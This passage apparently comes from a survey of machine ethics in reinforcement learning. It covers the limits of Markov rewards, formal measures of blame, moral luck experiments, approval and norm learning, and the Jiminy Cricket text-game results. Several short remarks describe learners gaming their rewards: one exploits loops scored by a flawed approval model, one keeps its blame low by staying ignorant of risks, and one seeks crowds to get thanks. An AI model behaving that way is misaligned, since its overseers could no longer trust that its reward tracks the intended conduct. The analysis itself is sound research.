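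All these designs end by adding the rewards together, which limits the behavior they can specify. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied these limits by imagining a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept and wants a reward that makes a learner, Bob, adopt one of them. They considered the standard kind of reward, called a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation, not on anything earlier. They proved that for some sets of acceptable policies, no such reward exists.

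In their simplest interesting example, Bob chooses between the same two actions in each of two situations. Alice accepts any policy that uses each action in exactly one situation. If we swap the actions' names in one situation, Alice demands that Bob do the same thing in both, which is a familiar moral requirement.

Suppose that two people come to the robot to claim lost wallets. The robot may ask for proof of identity or hand the wallet over on trust. Either policy is acceptable, but it has to treat the two people alike. Let x₁ be what the robot earns by asking the first person for proof and x₀ what it earns by not asking, and let y₁ and y₀ be the same for the second person. Then

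(x₁ + y₁) + (x₀ + y₀) = (x₁ + y₀) + (x₀ + y₁)

The left side adds the scores of the two fair policies, and the right side adds the scores of the two unfair ones. Both sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no choice of rewards can make both fair policies score higher than both unfair ones. If 10 is the highest score, and asking both people and asking neither each score 10, then asking only one of them must also score 10.

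*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a standard reward can only pick out the best actions in each situation separately, and any policy that combines those actions is also best. So no such reward can make a policy that involves chance the only best one. If the robot scores highest by tossing a coin between two people in equal need, it scores just as highly by always choosing the first.

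These restrictions also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four situations and three actions. Nearly every setting they tried produced some sets that no standard reward could express, and these became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them. A designer therefore needs to know where the agent will work, as the weights for the litter game and the car also suggest.

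Moral requirements often depend on what the agent did earlier, as with treating people alike, taking turns and keeping a promise. The designer can include that history in the description of the situation. If the description records whether the robot asked the first person for proof, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for treating the second person the same way and 0 otherwise, so that only the fair policies score highest. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise reports that a simple reconstruction of the situations resolves one of the counterexamples.

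This is a good reply, and it shows that the problem is more with a reward that ignores the past than with numbers as such. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards may depend on history, but they point out that there are far more histories than situations, which makes such rewards hard to learn from. The designer also has to decide what the robot should record. A robot that records whether it asked for proof, but not how politely, can't learn from this reward to be equally polite to everyone.

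The other reply is to give the robot several rewards and keep them separate. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that multidimensional rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the two wallets, two dimensions are enough. The first reward is +1 for asking the first person for proof and −1 for asking the second, and the second reward is the reverse. Without discounting, a robot that asks both people or neither scores 0 on each reward, while one that asks only one person scores +1 on one reward and −1 on the other. Requiring both totals to be at least 0 therefore selects exactly the fair policies.

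If the designer added these two rewards, every policy would score 0 and the distinction would disappear. So it matters whether a design keeps its rewards separate until the agent chooses a policy or combines them before the agent starts to learn, as the designs of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends separate rewards for another reason: people's values may conflict.

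### Moral words and the parts of a learner

Even when a reward produces the right behaviour, it is still an open question what the number means. Knoks and Slavkovik approach this question by sorting moral vocabulary into four main families and asking which apply to each part of a learning agent.

Verdicts such as "right" and "forbidden" are *deontic*, and judgements of degree such as "good" and "better" are *evaluative*. *Fittingness* words, such as "appropriate" and "justified", assess how someone responds to a situation, including which features of it they respond to. It is fitting to give money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, but not because most doctors have brown eyes. The last family concerns *reasons*, the facts that count for or against an action, such as the fact that people are dying.

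A reward comes in degrees, so it can only measure how good an action is in some respect or how strong a reason is. Policies and actions, by contrast, can be right, good or fitting. An action is good or bad according to the reward it brings immediately, and right if it belongs to the best policy. For example, driving over a bump may be bad in itself but right because it is part of the safest route.

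Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating a reward as a moral quantity. First, a single reward allows for only one way an act can be good, or only one kind of reason for it, whereas most acts are good in some ways and bad in others. Second, reasons such as promises and injuries differ in kind, so they should be "something more than mere numbers" that can always be added up. They also insist that an agent needs a moral reward separate from the reward for its own goals, because otherwise its best policy would be neither the most moral nor the most self-interested.

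They mention praiseworthiness and blameworthiness as another family but set it aside as less relevant to machines. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call E a measure of how praiseworthy an action is, but its value is the same whoever acts and whatever their motive. The agent that bins rubbish only because w is 7.1 receives the same praise as one that cares about its neighbours. E is therefore an evaluative judgement of the act and does not measure what the agent deserves.

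This classification clarifies what a designer claims by calling a policy moral, but it does not test whether the moral reward is correct. If R_v defines the moral domain in the sandwich-wrapper case, then dropping the wrapper is part of the morally right policy. Knoks and Slavkovik draw a similar conclusion about one of the three designs they examine.

### Cake, ghosts and a drowning child

That design comes from Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), who argued that reinforcement learning was a suitable framework for an ideal ethical agent. In their example "Cake or Death", an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The agent earns a reward of 1 for a cake if baking is ethical, or 3 for the killing if killing is ethical. It can also ask a companion, who reveals which act is ethical.

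If baking and killing are equally likely to be right, and the wrong choice earns nothing, baking at once earns an average reward of 0.5, killing at once earns 1.5, and asking first earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. So the agent asks first, which Abel, MacGlashan and Littman considered sensible.

Knoks and Slavkovik credit the design with having a "true" ethical reward, because that makes it meaningful to call the agent's behaviour moral at all. But the same reward implies that killing three people would sometimes be the morally best thing to do. They also object that asking is the best policy because it maximises expected reward, which they think has little to do with whether asking is moral. This second objection seems too strong, since a decent person who is unsure what is right often ought to ask.

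The calculation has a worse flaw, which appears if the companion leaves the room. The agent then compares 1.5 with 0.5 and kills three people on a 50% chance that killing is ethical. The rewards reflect how good each act would be if it were right, but they leave out blame, which would reflect how bad it would be if it were wrong. A penalty of more than 2 for wrongful killing would change the result, since killing would then be worth less than 0.5.

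Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) tried to teach restraint by example, using the video game Pac-Man. The standard game gives the player 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for eating them all and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. One learner inferred a reward that would explain demonstrations in which Pac-Man left the ghosts alone. Another simply maximised points. A third component selected which learner to follow at each moment, and the designers could adjust it to make Pac-Man either spare the ghosts or score more points.

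The inferred reward gave eating ghosts a weight of −0.97, but it also gave small positive weights to eating dots and larger ones to clearing the board. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this reward mixes the aims of the game with the intended moral penalties. They say the design therefore has no moral reward and no principled basis for calling any of its policies moral.

Demonstrations cannot by themselves reveal which of a player's aims are moral. Someone who watches a considerate person shopping sees her pay for her bread and choose the brown loaf, but nothing in her behaviour indicates that only paying is a matter of right and wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that the ghosts survive anyway, which is what a user would care about. That is a fair point about behaviour, at least within the game.

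The ranked values of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do best in this comparison. They use several moral rewards, so an act can be good in one respect and bad in another. Knoks and Slavkovik still have two complaints. One is that achievement is a matter of self-interest, so a designer who ranks it above any genuine moral value trains the agent to behave immorally some of the time. The designer can easily fix this by ranking achievement last, as in the 2023 car, where the agent pursues its own goal only among policies that are equally good morally.

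They also object that the ranking is the same everywhere. If a child is drowning on your way to a dinner you promised to have with a friend, the child's welfare matters more than the promise. But a promise to bring a diabetic her insulin matters more than keeping a child's shoes dry. No fixed order of welfare and promises gives the right answer in both cases. The same objection applies to the heavier penalty suggested for the agent in the passage, since some norms are minor and some good deeds save lives.

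Changing the order is quick with the 2023 method. After the long first calculation, sorting the policies and finding new weights takes about a hundredth of a second, even with seven values. But each order applies to a whole environment, which may contain both the promise and the child. The designer could subdivide the values, for example by separating serious promises from trivial ones, but would then have to judge in advance how serious each promise is.

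### Working with reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik would prefer designs that derive the overall verdict from the reasons for and against each act. Such a robot would store facts, such as "he would get hurt" or "I promised", together with what each fact counts for and how strongly. The strength of a reason could vary from case to case. The robot could also name the reasons behind a decision, whereas an agent with only a reward can defend its decision only by saying that it maximised the reward.

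A reward function and a design based on reasons still differ after the decision. Suppose saving the child adds 10 to the reward and breaking the promise subtracts 1. The total is 9, the same as for saving a slightly less endangered child with no promise to break. In a design based on reasons, the promise stays on record as a reason that was outweighed, which explains why the rescuer should still apologise to her friend.

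Agents that weigh reasons already exist in an early form. In 2024, Knoks, Alcaraz and Streit proposed using heuristic search to estimate the weights of reasons. The designer still has to say which facts count as reasons and how they combine, and can get this wrong as easily as a table of rewards. But the mistake would be easier to find. If the robot explained that it had hit its neighbour because two pieces of rubbish outweighed his injury, it would be clear what to correct.

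They could also correct the robot in words, using a rebuke such as "You could have hurt him" to tell it which reason it gave too little weight. A robot that stores reasons could then give that reason more weight the next time someone is in its way, whereas a −1 would lower the value of throwing things in that particular passage.

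## Calculating how blameworthy an action is

In the litter game, the agent loses 1 for hitting its neighbour, whether it aimed at him or could not have known he was there. People usually care about this difference, and a few computer scientists have tried to account for it by calculating blame from what an agent caused, what it knew, and what alternatives it had.

### Eleven voters and ten marksmen

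On the simplest account of causation, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By that test nobody causes an 11–0 election victory, because the winner could have spared any one of the votes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, ask instead how much else would have to change before a single vote mattered:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

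Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides, making it 6–5, before one more switch could reverse the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. Anyone whose act was not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

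The measure does not always reflect how many people shared in the result. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a responsibility of 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election, although each of them could point out that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede this and say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Responsibility also ignores what the agent knew. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a responsibility of 1 even if she had no reason to expect it. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame as expected responsibility. They list the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, and average the responsibility over them:

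degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × responsibility in that situation

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The doctor's blame depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. It may be 0 if the calculation uses her own beliefs, but it is high if the calculation uses what she should have learned from medical literature that warned of the side effect. Chockler and Halpern leave this choice open. They also leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they think moral questions require both.

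### The chance of harm and the cost of avoiding it

Fourteen years later, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added the alternatives. Their measure compares an act a with another act a′ that the agent could have chosen, and starts with how much more likely a made the harm:

δ = max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′))

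This cannot be the whole of blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for doing nothing. So the formula reduces blame when the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

Here c is the cost of an act, and N sets how much costs matter. N must be larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less costs reduce blame.

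Suppose the delivery robot can cut through a crowded courtyard, with a 0.3 chance of knocking someone over, or take the street, with a 0.1 chance. The street route's cost is 2 higher, and N is 10. Then δ = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the cost factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, and the robot's blameworthiness for cutting through the courtyard is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

When there are several alternatives, an action's blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. If the robot could also wait until the courtyard was empty, at an extra cost of 4 and with no risk, the short cut would score 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Going round would score 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, up from 0 when the short cut was the only other option. So the designer has to think of every option the robot ought to have considered.

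Groups are a problem for the formula. If each fisherman in a large fleet rightly expects all the others to overfish, his own catch hardly affects whether the stock collapses, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. But the fleet, treated as a single agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the 2004 measure to divide the group's blame among its members, but do not work out how.

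They define praiseworthiness separately. It would be odd to praise Bob just for not shooting Tom, so they compare an act with a default, such as doing nothing. Praiseworthiness increases with how much the agent gives up to act, and is 0 if the agent did not intend the good outcome. (Their printed formula for acts that require a sacrifice seems to contain an error, since it can give values above their intended maximum of 1.) Comparing acts with a default fits the evidence that people praise what goes beyond the expected, but someone still has to choose the default.

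### An agent that avoids starting fires

None of these definitions can train an agent by itself. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) turns a causal definition of blame into a reward. In its example, an agent camping in a dry forest earns 10 for camping at a safe spot and 20 for camping at an unsafe spot that is easier to reach, where its campfire will burn the forest down. The agent loses 100 if the forest burns, and a pyromaniac always burns it down in the end. The agent's total is therefore 10 − 100 = −90 at the safe spot and 20 − 100 = −80 at the unsafe one, so an ordinary learner camps at the unsafe spot.

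If the forest is certain to burn, the unsafe campfire adds nothing to the chance of a fire, so δ is 0 and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula assigns no blame. They accept the same result for Frankfurt's Jones, who intends and commits a murder that Black would have steered him into if he had wavered. If Black is certain to succeed, Jones has a blameworthiness of 0. They reply that such certainty is unrealistic, and that any doubt about Black's powers makes Jones blameworthy to some degree. But if Black would succeed 95% of the time, the degree is at most 0.05, which is very little for a murderer. They treat causation and intention as further components of moral responsibility but do not say how to combine the three, so a designer who used blameworthiness alone as a signal would leave out the other two.

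Herlau's method starts from causation. The designer supplies a diagram in which the forest burns if the agent camps unsafely or the pyromaniac strikes. After each fire, the program works out which events were causes, using a definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. An unsafe campfire counts as a cause even if the pyromaniac would have burned the forest anyway. The program then estimates how far the agent could influence each cause, by comparing two waiting times:

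B = 1 − (expected time until the event, given what the agent did) / (longest expected time the agent could have secured)

When the forest burns, the agent loses 100 × B instead of the full 100, using the cause with the highest B. It learns from this reward by Q-learning, a standard method that updates action values much as the wallet robot does.

Herlau measures time because simple frequencies would mislead the agent. A round ends when the forest burns, so the pyromaniac never strikes in rounds where the agent has already burned it. An agent that relied on frequencies would therefore infer that it could prevent arson by starting the fire itself.

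In the experiment, B was 0.989 for the unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's act. This made unsafe camping worth 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 and safe camping worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The 50 agents Herlau trained this way averaged −90.0 on the original reward, which means they camped safely, while ordinary Q-learners averaged −80.0. When the agents' actions sometimes had no effect, B for the campfire fell to 0.74, but the agents still camped safely.

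The forest burns in either case, so the agent has learned to avoid being to blame for the fire without saving any of the forest. It might do more if it could delay the fire. If calling a ranger would delay the pyromaniac from step 10 to step 40, failing to call would give B = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75, and the agent would lose 75. Oddly, because B uses a ratio, bringing a fire forward from two minutes to one gives the same B of 0.5 as bringing it forward from two years to one.

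The agent's restraint also depends on the size of the penalty for a fire, which is 100. With the estimated values of B, a penalty below about 10 would make unsafe camping the better choice again, even though the agent's estimate of its own blame would be the same. Herlau grants that a designer could get the same behaviour by adjusting the reward directly, for example by adding a penalty for unsafe camping. The advantage of his method is that the agent learns for itself which causes it can influence, so the designer need not list every careless act.

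The 2004 measure gives 1/2 for lighting the unsafe fire when the pyromaniac is certain to light one too. The 2018 formula gives 0 and Herlau's gives 0.989, so the three cannot all be measuring the same thing.

### How people blame the unlucky

One way to choose among the definitions is to see which best matches how people assign blame. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk and lose control of their cars on the snow. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

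What someone is to blame for seems to depend on things beyond their control, which philosophers call *moral luck*. But many people also believe we are to blame only for what we can control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this conflict a standard problem in philosophy in the 1970s.

Cushman gave people short stories, such as one about Jenny, who welds a piece of metal while her partner holds it. The stories varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed that the heat would reach it, and whether it did. Different people then judged how wrong her behaviour was, whether it was permissible, and how much blame or punishment she deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in each judgement that each factor explained:

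| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure has the same value whether or not anyone gets hurt. It therefore resembles people's judgements of wrongness more than their judgements of blame, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner partly acknowledge when they discuss Cushman's results. The match is incomplete because the formula ignores what Jenny wanted, which affected how wrong people thought her behaviour was.

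In a further experiment, Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, but the partner then picked up a different piece of hot metal and got burned anyway. People blamed her less for the attempt than when nobody got hurt. Cushman explains this by two processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the state of mind behind it. When the partner's own mistake explains the burn, people conclude that Jenny didn't cause it, and they give her intention less weight. A robot that learned from such blame would be penalized less for a failed attack if its victim had an accident soon afterwards.

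When people look for a cause, they can also punish someone who did nothing wrong. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016) described a doctor who chooses a treatment with a 66% chance of success over one with a 33% chance, although he could publish a prestigious paper if the patient fails to recover. The patient does not recover. People assigned this doctor more punishment than one who had to use the better treatment because the patient was allergic to the other, even though they thought doctors who chose freely had better characters. The 2018 formula gives the free choice a blameworthiness of 0, because no alternative was safer. A robot that learned from people's punishments would have an incentive to get rid of its alternatives before acting.

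Some of the effect that outcomes have on blame may be a mistake that people would correct if they could. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery described two mothers who each leave a two-year-old beside a filling bath for five minutes. Anna's son drowns and Beth's is unharmed. When 95 people read both stories, 87% blamed the mothers equally, though only 64% gave them equal punishment. When people read only one story, those who read about Anna judged the mother more harshly than those who read about Beth. They also thought an accident had been more probable (59% on average, compared with 47%) and that the mother had more reason to expect one. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), Kneer and Skoczeń found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 people. The outcome changed how probable people thought the harm had been, which in turn changed how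 negligent they judged the person to be.

Updating on the outcome is sometimes rational. If an observer thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, her average estimate is 30%. By Bayes' rule, seeing one accident raises it to 43%, and seeing none lowers it to 24%. But neither mother could have known how things would turn out, so the later estimate is a poor guide to how careful each should have been.

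Researchers disagree about whether people's judgments of blame work more like their judgments of punishment, as Cushman found, or of wrongness, as Kneer and Machery found. Nobes and colleagues (2023) report that the outcome of an accident affects blame mainly by making the person who caused it seem more negligent, but also affects punishment directly. In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) accept that outcomes matter both directly and through perceived negligence, and they group blame with punishment. They add that people who are distracted or short of time rely more on outcomes and excuse strangers' accidents less readily than relatives'. These effects are a concern for designers who pay strangers to rate a robot's conduct quickly.

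### Training on luck

Blame that depends on luck is unfair, but a robot can still learn the right lesson from it. Suppose that people blame the delivery robot with −1 whenever it knocks someone over and otherwise say nothing. Over many trips, the short cut averages −0.3 and the safer way round averages −0.1. The difference is 0.2, which is the δ in the formula, and nobody had to know the probabilities. The robot doesn't deserve the blame for an accident on the way round, but it is blamed three times as often on the short cut.

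Chockler and Halpern illustrate the same connection with an example about money from Glenn Shafer. Joe sprays his field with an insecticide that raises his neighbour's risk of a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected damage from the spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1/3, so Joe's share is $100. Joe would have to pay in 30% of cases, which comes to $30 on average. Blame before and after the event can agree in the long run if the later blame is scaled by the probability that the agent caused the harm.

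Cushman has suggested that punishing people for accidents has a similar use. According to the Harvard Gazette (2009), he thinks it may teach others to "watch out", though he also asks whether focusing on intent might be fairer. *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, argues that moral luck serves an adaptive purpose.

However, the robot needs about thirty trips by each route to be fairly sure that the way round is safer (a gap of two standard errors), and it will knock over about twelve people in the process. A robot with a large step size may also draw the wrong conclusion from one accident. If its estimates are −0.3 for the courtyard and −0.1 for the way round, and α is 0.5, a single accident on the way round lowers that route's estimate to −0.55, and the robot goes back to the courtyard. When a harm happens once in ten thousand trips, the robot will receive no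 blame for it for years, and then a single accident will lower its estimate far too much.

A signal based on the risk beforehand avoids these problems, because the robot can learn from its first trip without hurting anyone. It is the better choice when someone has good estimates of the risks. If people supply the estimates, those people should judge the act before they learn how it turned out, or compare it with the same act with better luck, as the readers of both stories about the mothers did. When nobody knows the risks, outcomes are the only source of information, and the robot should collect them in a simulation.

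### What the designer still has to supply

The calculation behind the robot's 0.16 is simple and anyone can check it, but the result depends on several numbers that someone had to choose.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect of cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. The short cut scores 0.196 if N is 100 instead of 10, and 0.04 if N is 2.5. The designer also decides which costs count. Danger to a rescuer seems like a good excuse for not acting, and a delivery company's lost profit seems like a poor one, but a cost of 2 in the formula could stand for either.

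Some of the probabilities are factual, but others require a judgement about what the agent should have believed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want to calculate blame from the beliefs of a drunk driver who feels sure that he will get home safely. If the robot believed that the courtyard carried a risk of only 0.12, its blameworthiness by its own estimates would be 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, a tenth of the earlier figure, and it could keep its blame low by never learning how dangerous the courtyard was. The alternative is to use the probabilities it should have had, but choosing them means judging how much care the robot owes to other people, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect little agreement on what a reasonable person would believe.

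The result depends most on how the designer lists the harms, because the formula measures blameworthiness for one outcome at a time and does not include how bad that outcome is. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. If the designer lists "the five die" as one harm and "the one dies" as another, pulling the lever has a blameworthiness of 1 for the single death. Not pulling it has a blameworthiness of a little less than 1 for the five deaths, because pulling takes some effort. An agent that minimised blameworthiness would let the five die. If the designer lists each death separately, the blameworthiness of not pulling the lever adds up to almost 5, so the agent pulls it. Most people would prefer the second list, but they would be relying on their own view that five deaths are worse than one.

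The formula adds two moral commitments of its own to these inputs. It assigns no blame for a harm that no alternative would have made less likely, and it assigns less blame as the cost of avoiding the harm rises. The case of Jones shows that people can reasonably reject one of these commitments. Writing them down also helps people find where they disagree. If two designers calculate 0.16 and 0.04 for the same short cut, they can see that they disagree about N, not about how crowded the courtyard is.

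But using the formula does not correct a designer's wrong idea of harm. The pickpockets could list "the owner gets the wallet back" as the harm. Returning the wallet makes this harm certain, and keeping the wallet would have prevented it at no extra cost, so the robot's blameworthiness for returning the wallet would be 1, the maximum.

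## Learning to predict other people's approval

A designer who calculates blame has to list the possible harms in advance. A learner could instead find out from people's responses which acts they approve of. It also needs to predict their approval, because praise stops. The wallet robot's value for returning wallets soon faded when owners said nothing, and an approval model can prevent this by supplying a predicted response when there is no real one.

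### When the caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, studied this problem with a simulated learner on a five-by-five grid. The learner could turn on the spot without penalty but lost 0.045 points for each step forward. A "caregiver" gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square, so walking four steps to the square was worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left. The same walk was now worth −0.18, while standing still was worth 0, so the learner soon stopped going to the square.

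A second learner stored the caregiver's rewards and trained a network to predict them from the situation and the action. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the predicted caregiver reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. After the caregiver left, this learner reached the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

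It could also learn new routes from its own predictions. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on grids with one obstacle and then moved it to grids with five, it did better than a learner that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's rewards. They explain that the network only has to identify which single step deserves a reward, whereas a policy has to get a whole sequence of steps right. A learner can therefore predict what would earn approval in a new place before it has learned how to achieve it.

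The method depends on accurate predictions. When the network was trained on only a twelfth of the data, the learner's predicted reward kept rising after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the square less often. It had found loops that the network scored highly. Unlike the teachers of the cartoon dogs, the caregiver had rewarded only the right thing, and the loops came from errors in the network's predictions.

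Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether a learner would keep helping another player without a caregiver present. A boulder blocked the other player's way to the green square, and the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player reached the square. After the caregiver left, the learner with the internal model kept clearing the way in new layouts, while the learner without one stopped.

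This is a good result for praise as a training signal, since the learner kept helping when no one was there to reward it. But the caregiver had rewarded exactly the right event. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it would be more natural to praise the learner for moving the boulder, because that is when it finishes its part. A learner that took such praise literally would conclude that moving boulders was the goal, and might move boulders that were in nobody's way. The internal model is also more limited than Smith's inner judge. It reproduces the caregiver's verdicts after the caregiver has gone, but gives the learner no grounds for overruling them. A learner trained by a gang of pickpockets would therefore keep stealing after leaving the gang.

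Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner cares about social reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, proposed in 2025 that humans care about it because of an innate "approval reward". He thinks the brain produces this reward when we believe another person, especially someone we admire, thinks well of us. Imagining that person's opinion can be enough, so we can feel proud of a good deed that nobody saw.

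Byrnes proposes that approval reward leads people to follow the norms of those they look up to, and to disapprove when others break them. It also leads them to seek status, because admiration for wealth or cleverness is as rewarding as admiration for honesty. Byrnes supports this hypothesis about the brain mostly with everyday observations, but it explains why the same person may return a lost wallet and then tell everyone about it. A robot with an approval model could also develop both habits. If its model predicts more thanks in front of a crowd than on an empty street, the robot has a reason to look for crowds.

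### Learning norms from punishment

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that, unlike the wallet robot, judge one another's acts. Every agent observes all the punishments in its world and uses them to train a classifier, Ψ, which estimates the probability that the group would punish a given behaviour. When an agent could have punished another but did not, the classifier counts this as approval. The agent then receives an extra reward, which depends on whether it punishes as the group would:

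- +α if it punishes and Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes and Ψ is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments β was twice α, which discouraged agents from punishing when the group would not.

In one world the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berries it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can see who has been planting.

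Agents with the classifier coordinated better than agents without it. On average, one colour came to cover more than half the field, and the group's total reward rose even after subtracting the harm from punishments. The agents punished different behaviour, but no more often than before.

Some groups, however, settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to approve of planting blue, and the extra reward strengthened the habit. Vinitsky and colleagues accept this result and compare it with the arbitrariness of many human norms. In their simulation, behaviour is wrong only in the sense that the group has punished similar behaviour.

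The classifiers could also lose what they had learned. In a second world, where the agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the group's reward rose quickly and then declined unless the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a certain time. One possible reason is that once everyone obeys a norm, the classifier gets no new examples of punishment for breaking it and loses what it learned from earlier ones.

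In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the norms and tested how well agents learned them. Eight agents looked for berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, further berries were worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay was so long that agents never learned on their own to avoid the poison.

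The agents did learn to avoid the poisonous berry when eating it was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo appeared in a different colour to the others, who could then punish it. The punisher earned 15 points and the offender lost 35, so each punishment lowered the group's total by 20. A healthy agent earned 3 points more per berry than a poisoned one, so the group made up this loss if the punishment kept an agent healthy for seven more berries.

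The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. For a period in the middle of training, groups with this "silly rule" earned more than groups with only the useful rule. Agents had more violations to punish, so they became good at punishing sooner. The same skill works for any taboo, and quick punishment made it easier for the others to learn which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

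When the researchers put agents alone in a room with one berry, those trained under both rules avoided the harmless taboo berry as well as the poisonous one. The taboo against poison protected agents from a harm they could not detect, but only because the experimenters knew which berry was poisonous and attached the punishment to it. In the coloured-berry world, punishment had no such link to the agents' welfare, and some groups ended up enforcing blue.

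People also learn arbitrary rules from feedback, though they may weigh these rules against other things they care about. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two groups of hostages to save. A picture of a die represented each group, with small figures inside the dots. Both groups had the same number of people, but the experimenters called a choice "correct" if it followed a hidden rule, such as saving the group whose die had more dots. People learned the rule over 30 rounds and kept following it for 20 more without feedback.

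In a second experiment, with 240 new participants, one group was larger in the later rounds. Participants who had to break the rule about dots to save the larger group did so 66% of the time on average, while those who had never received feedback saved it in 89% of the same choices. So most people let the number of lives override the rule, but the training still affected their choices, especially among those who had learned the rule most consistently. An agent whose only reward is predicted approval has no separate concern for lives to weigh against what its teachers called correct.

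### An artificial conscience for text games

An approval model can also restrain an agent that already has another goal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tried this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventure games from the 1980s in which the player types commands such as "take lamp". Over six months, annotators read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled every morally relevant event. When the researchers followed expert players through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. They counted an action as immoral if it was bad in some respect, even if something else might justify it. In one game, the player earns points by gruesomely killing a lizard.

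The agent learned action values from the games' points. A separate language model, trained on people's judgements of everyday behaviour, gave each possible action an immorality score, f(a). If this score exceeded a threshold, τ, the agent subtracted 10 from the action's value before choosing:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 if f(a) > τ, and Q(s, a) otherwise

For comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues tried the more usual method of subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. They also tested both methods with the annotators' labels in place of the language model's scores. The immorality figures below add up the severity, from 1 to 3, of everything the agent did to harm others in one round:

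| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral correction | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Lower reward, model's scores | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lower action value, model's scores | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Lower reward, annotators' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lower action value, annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

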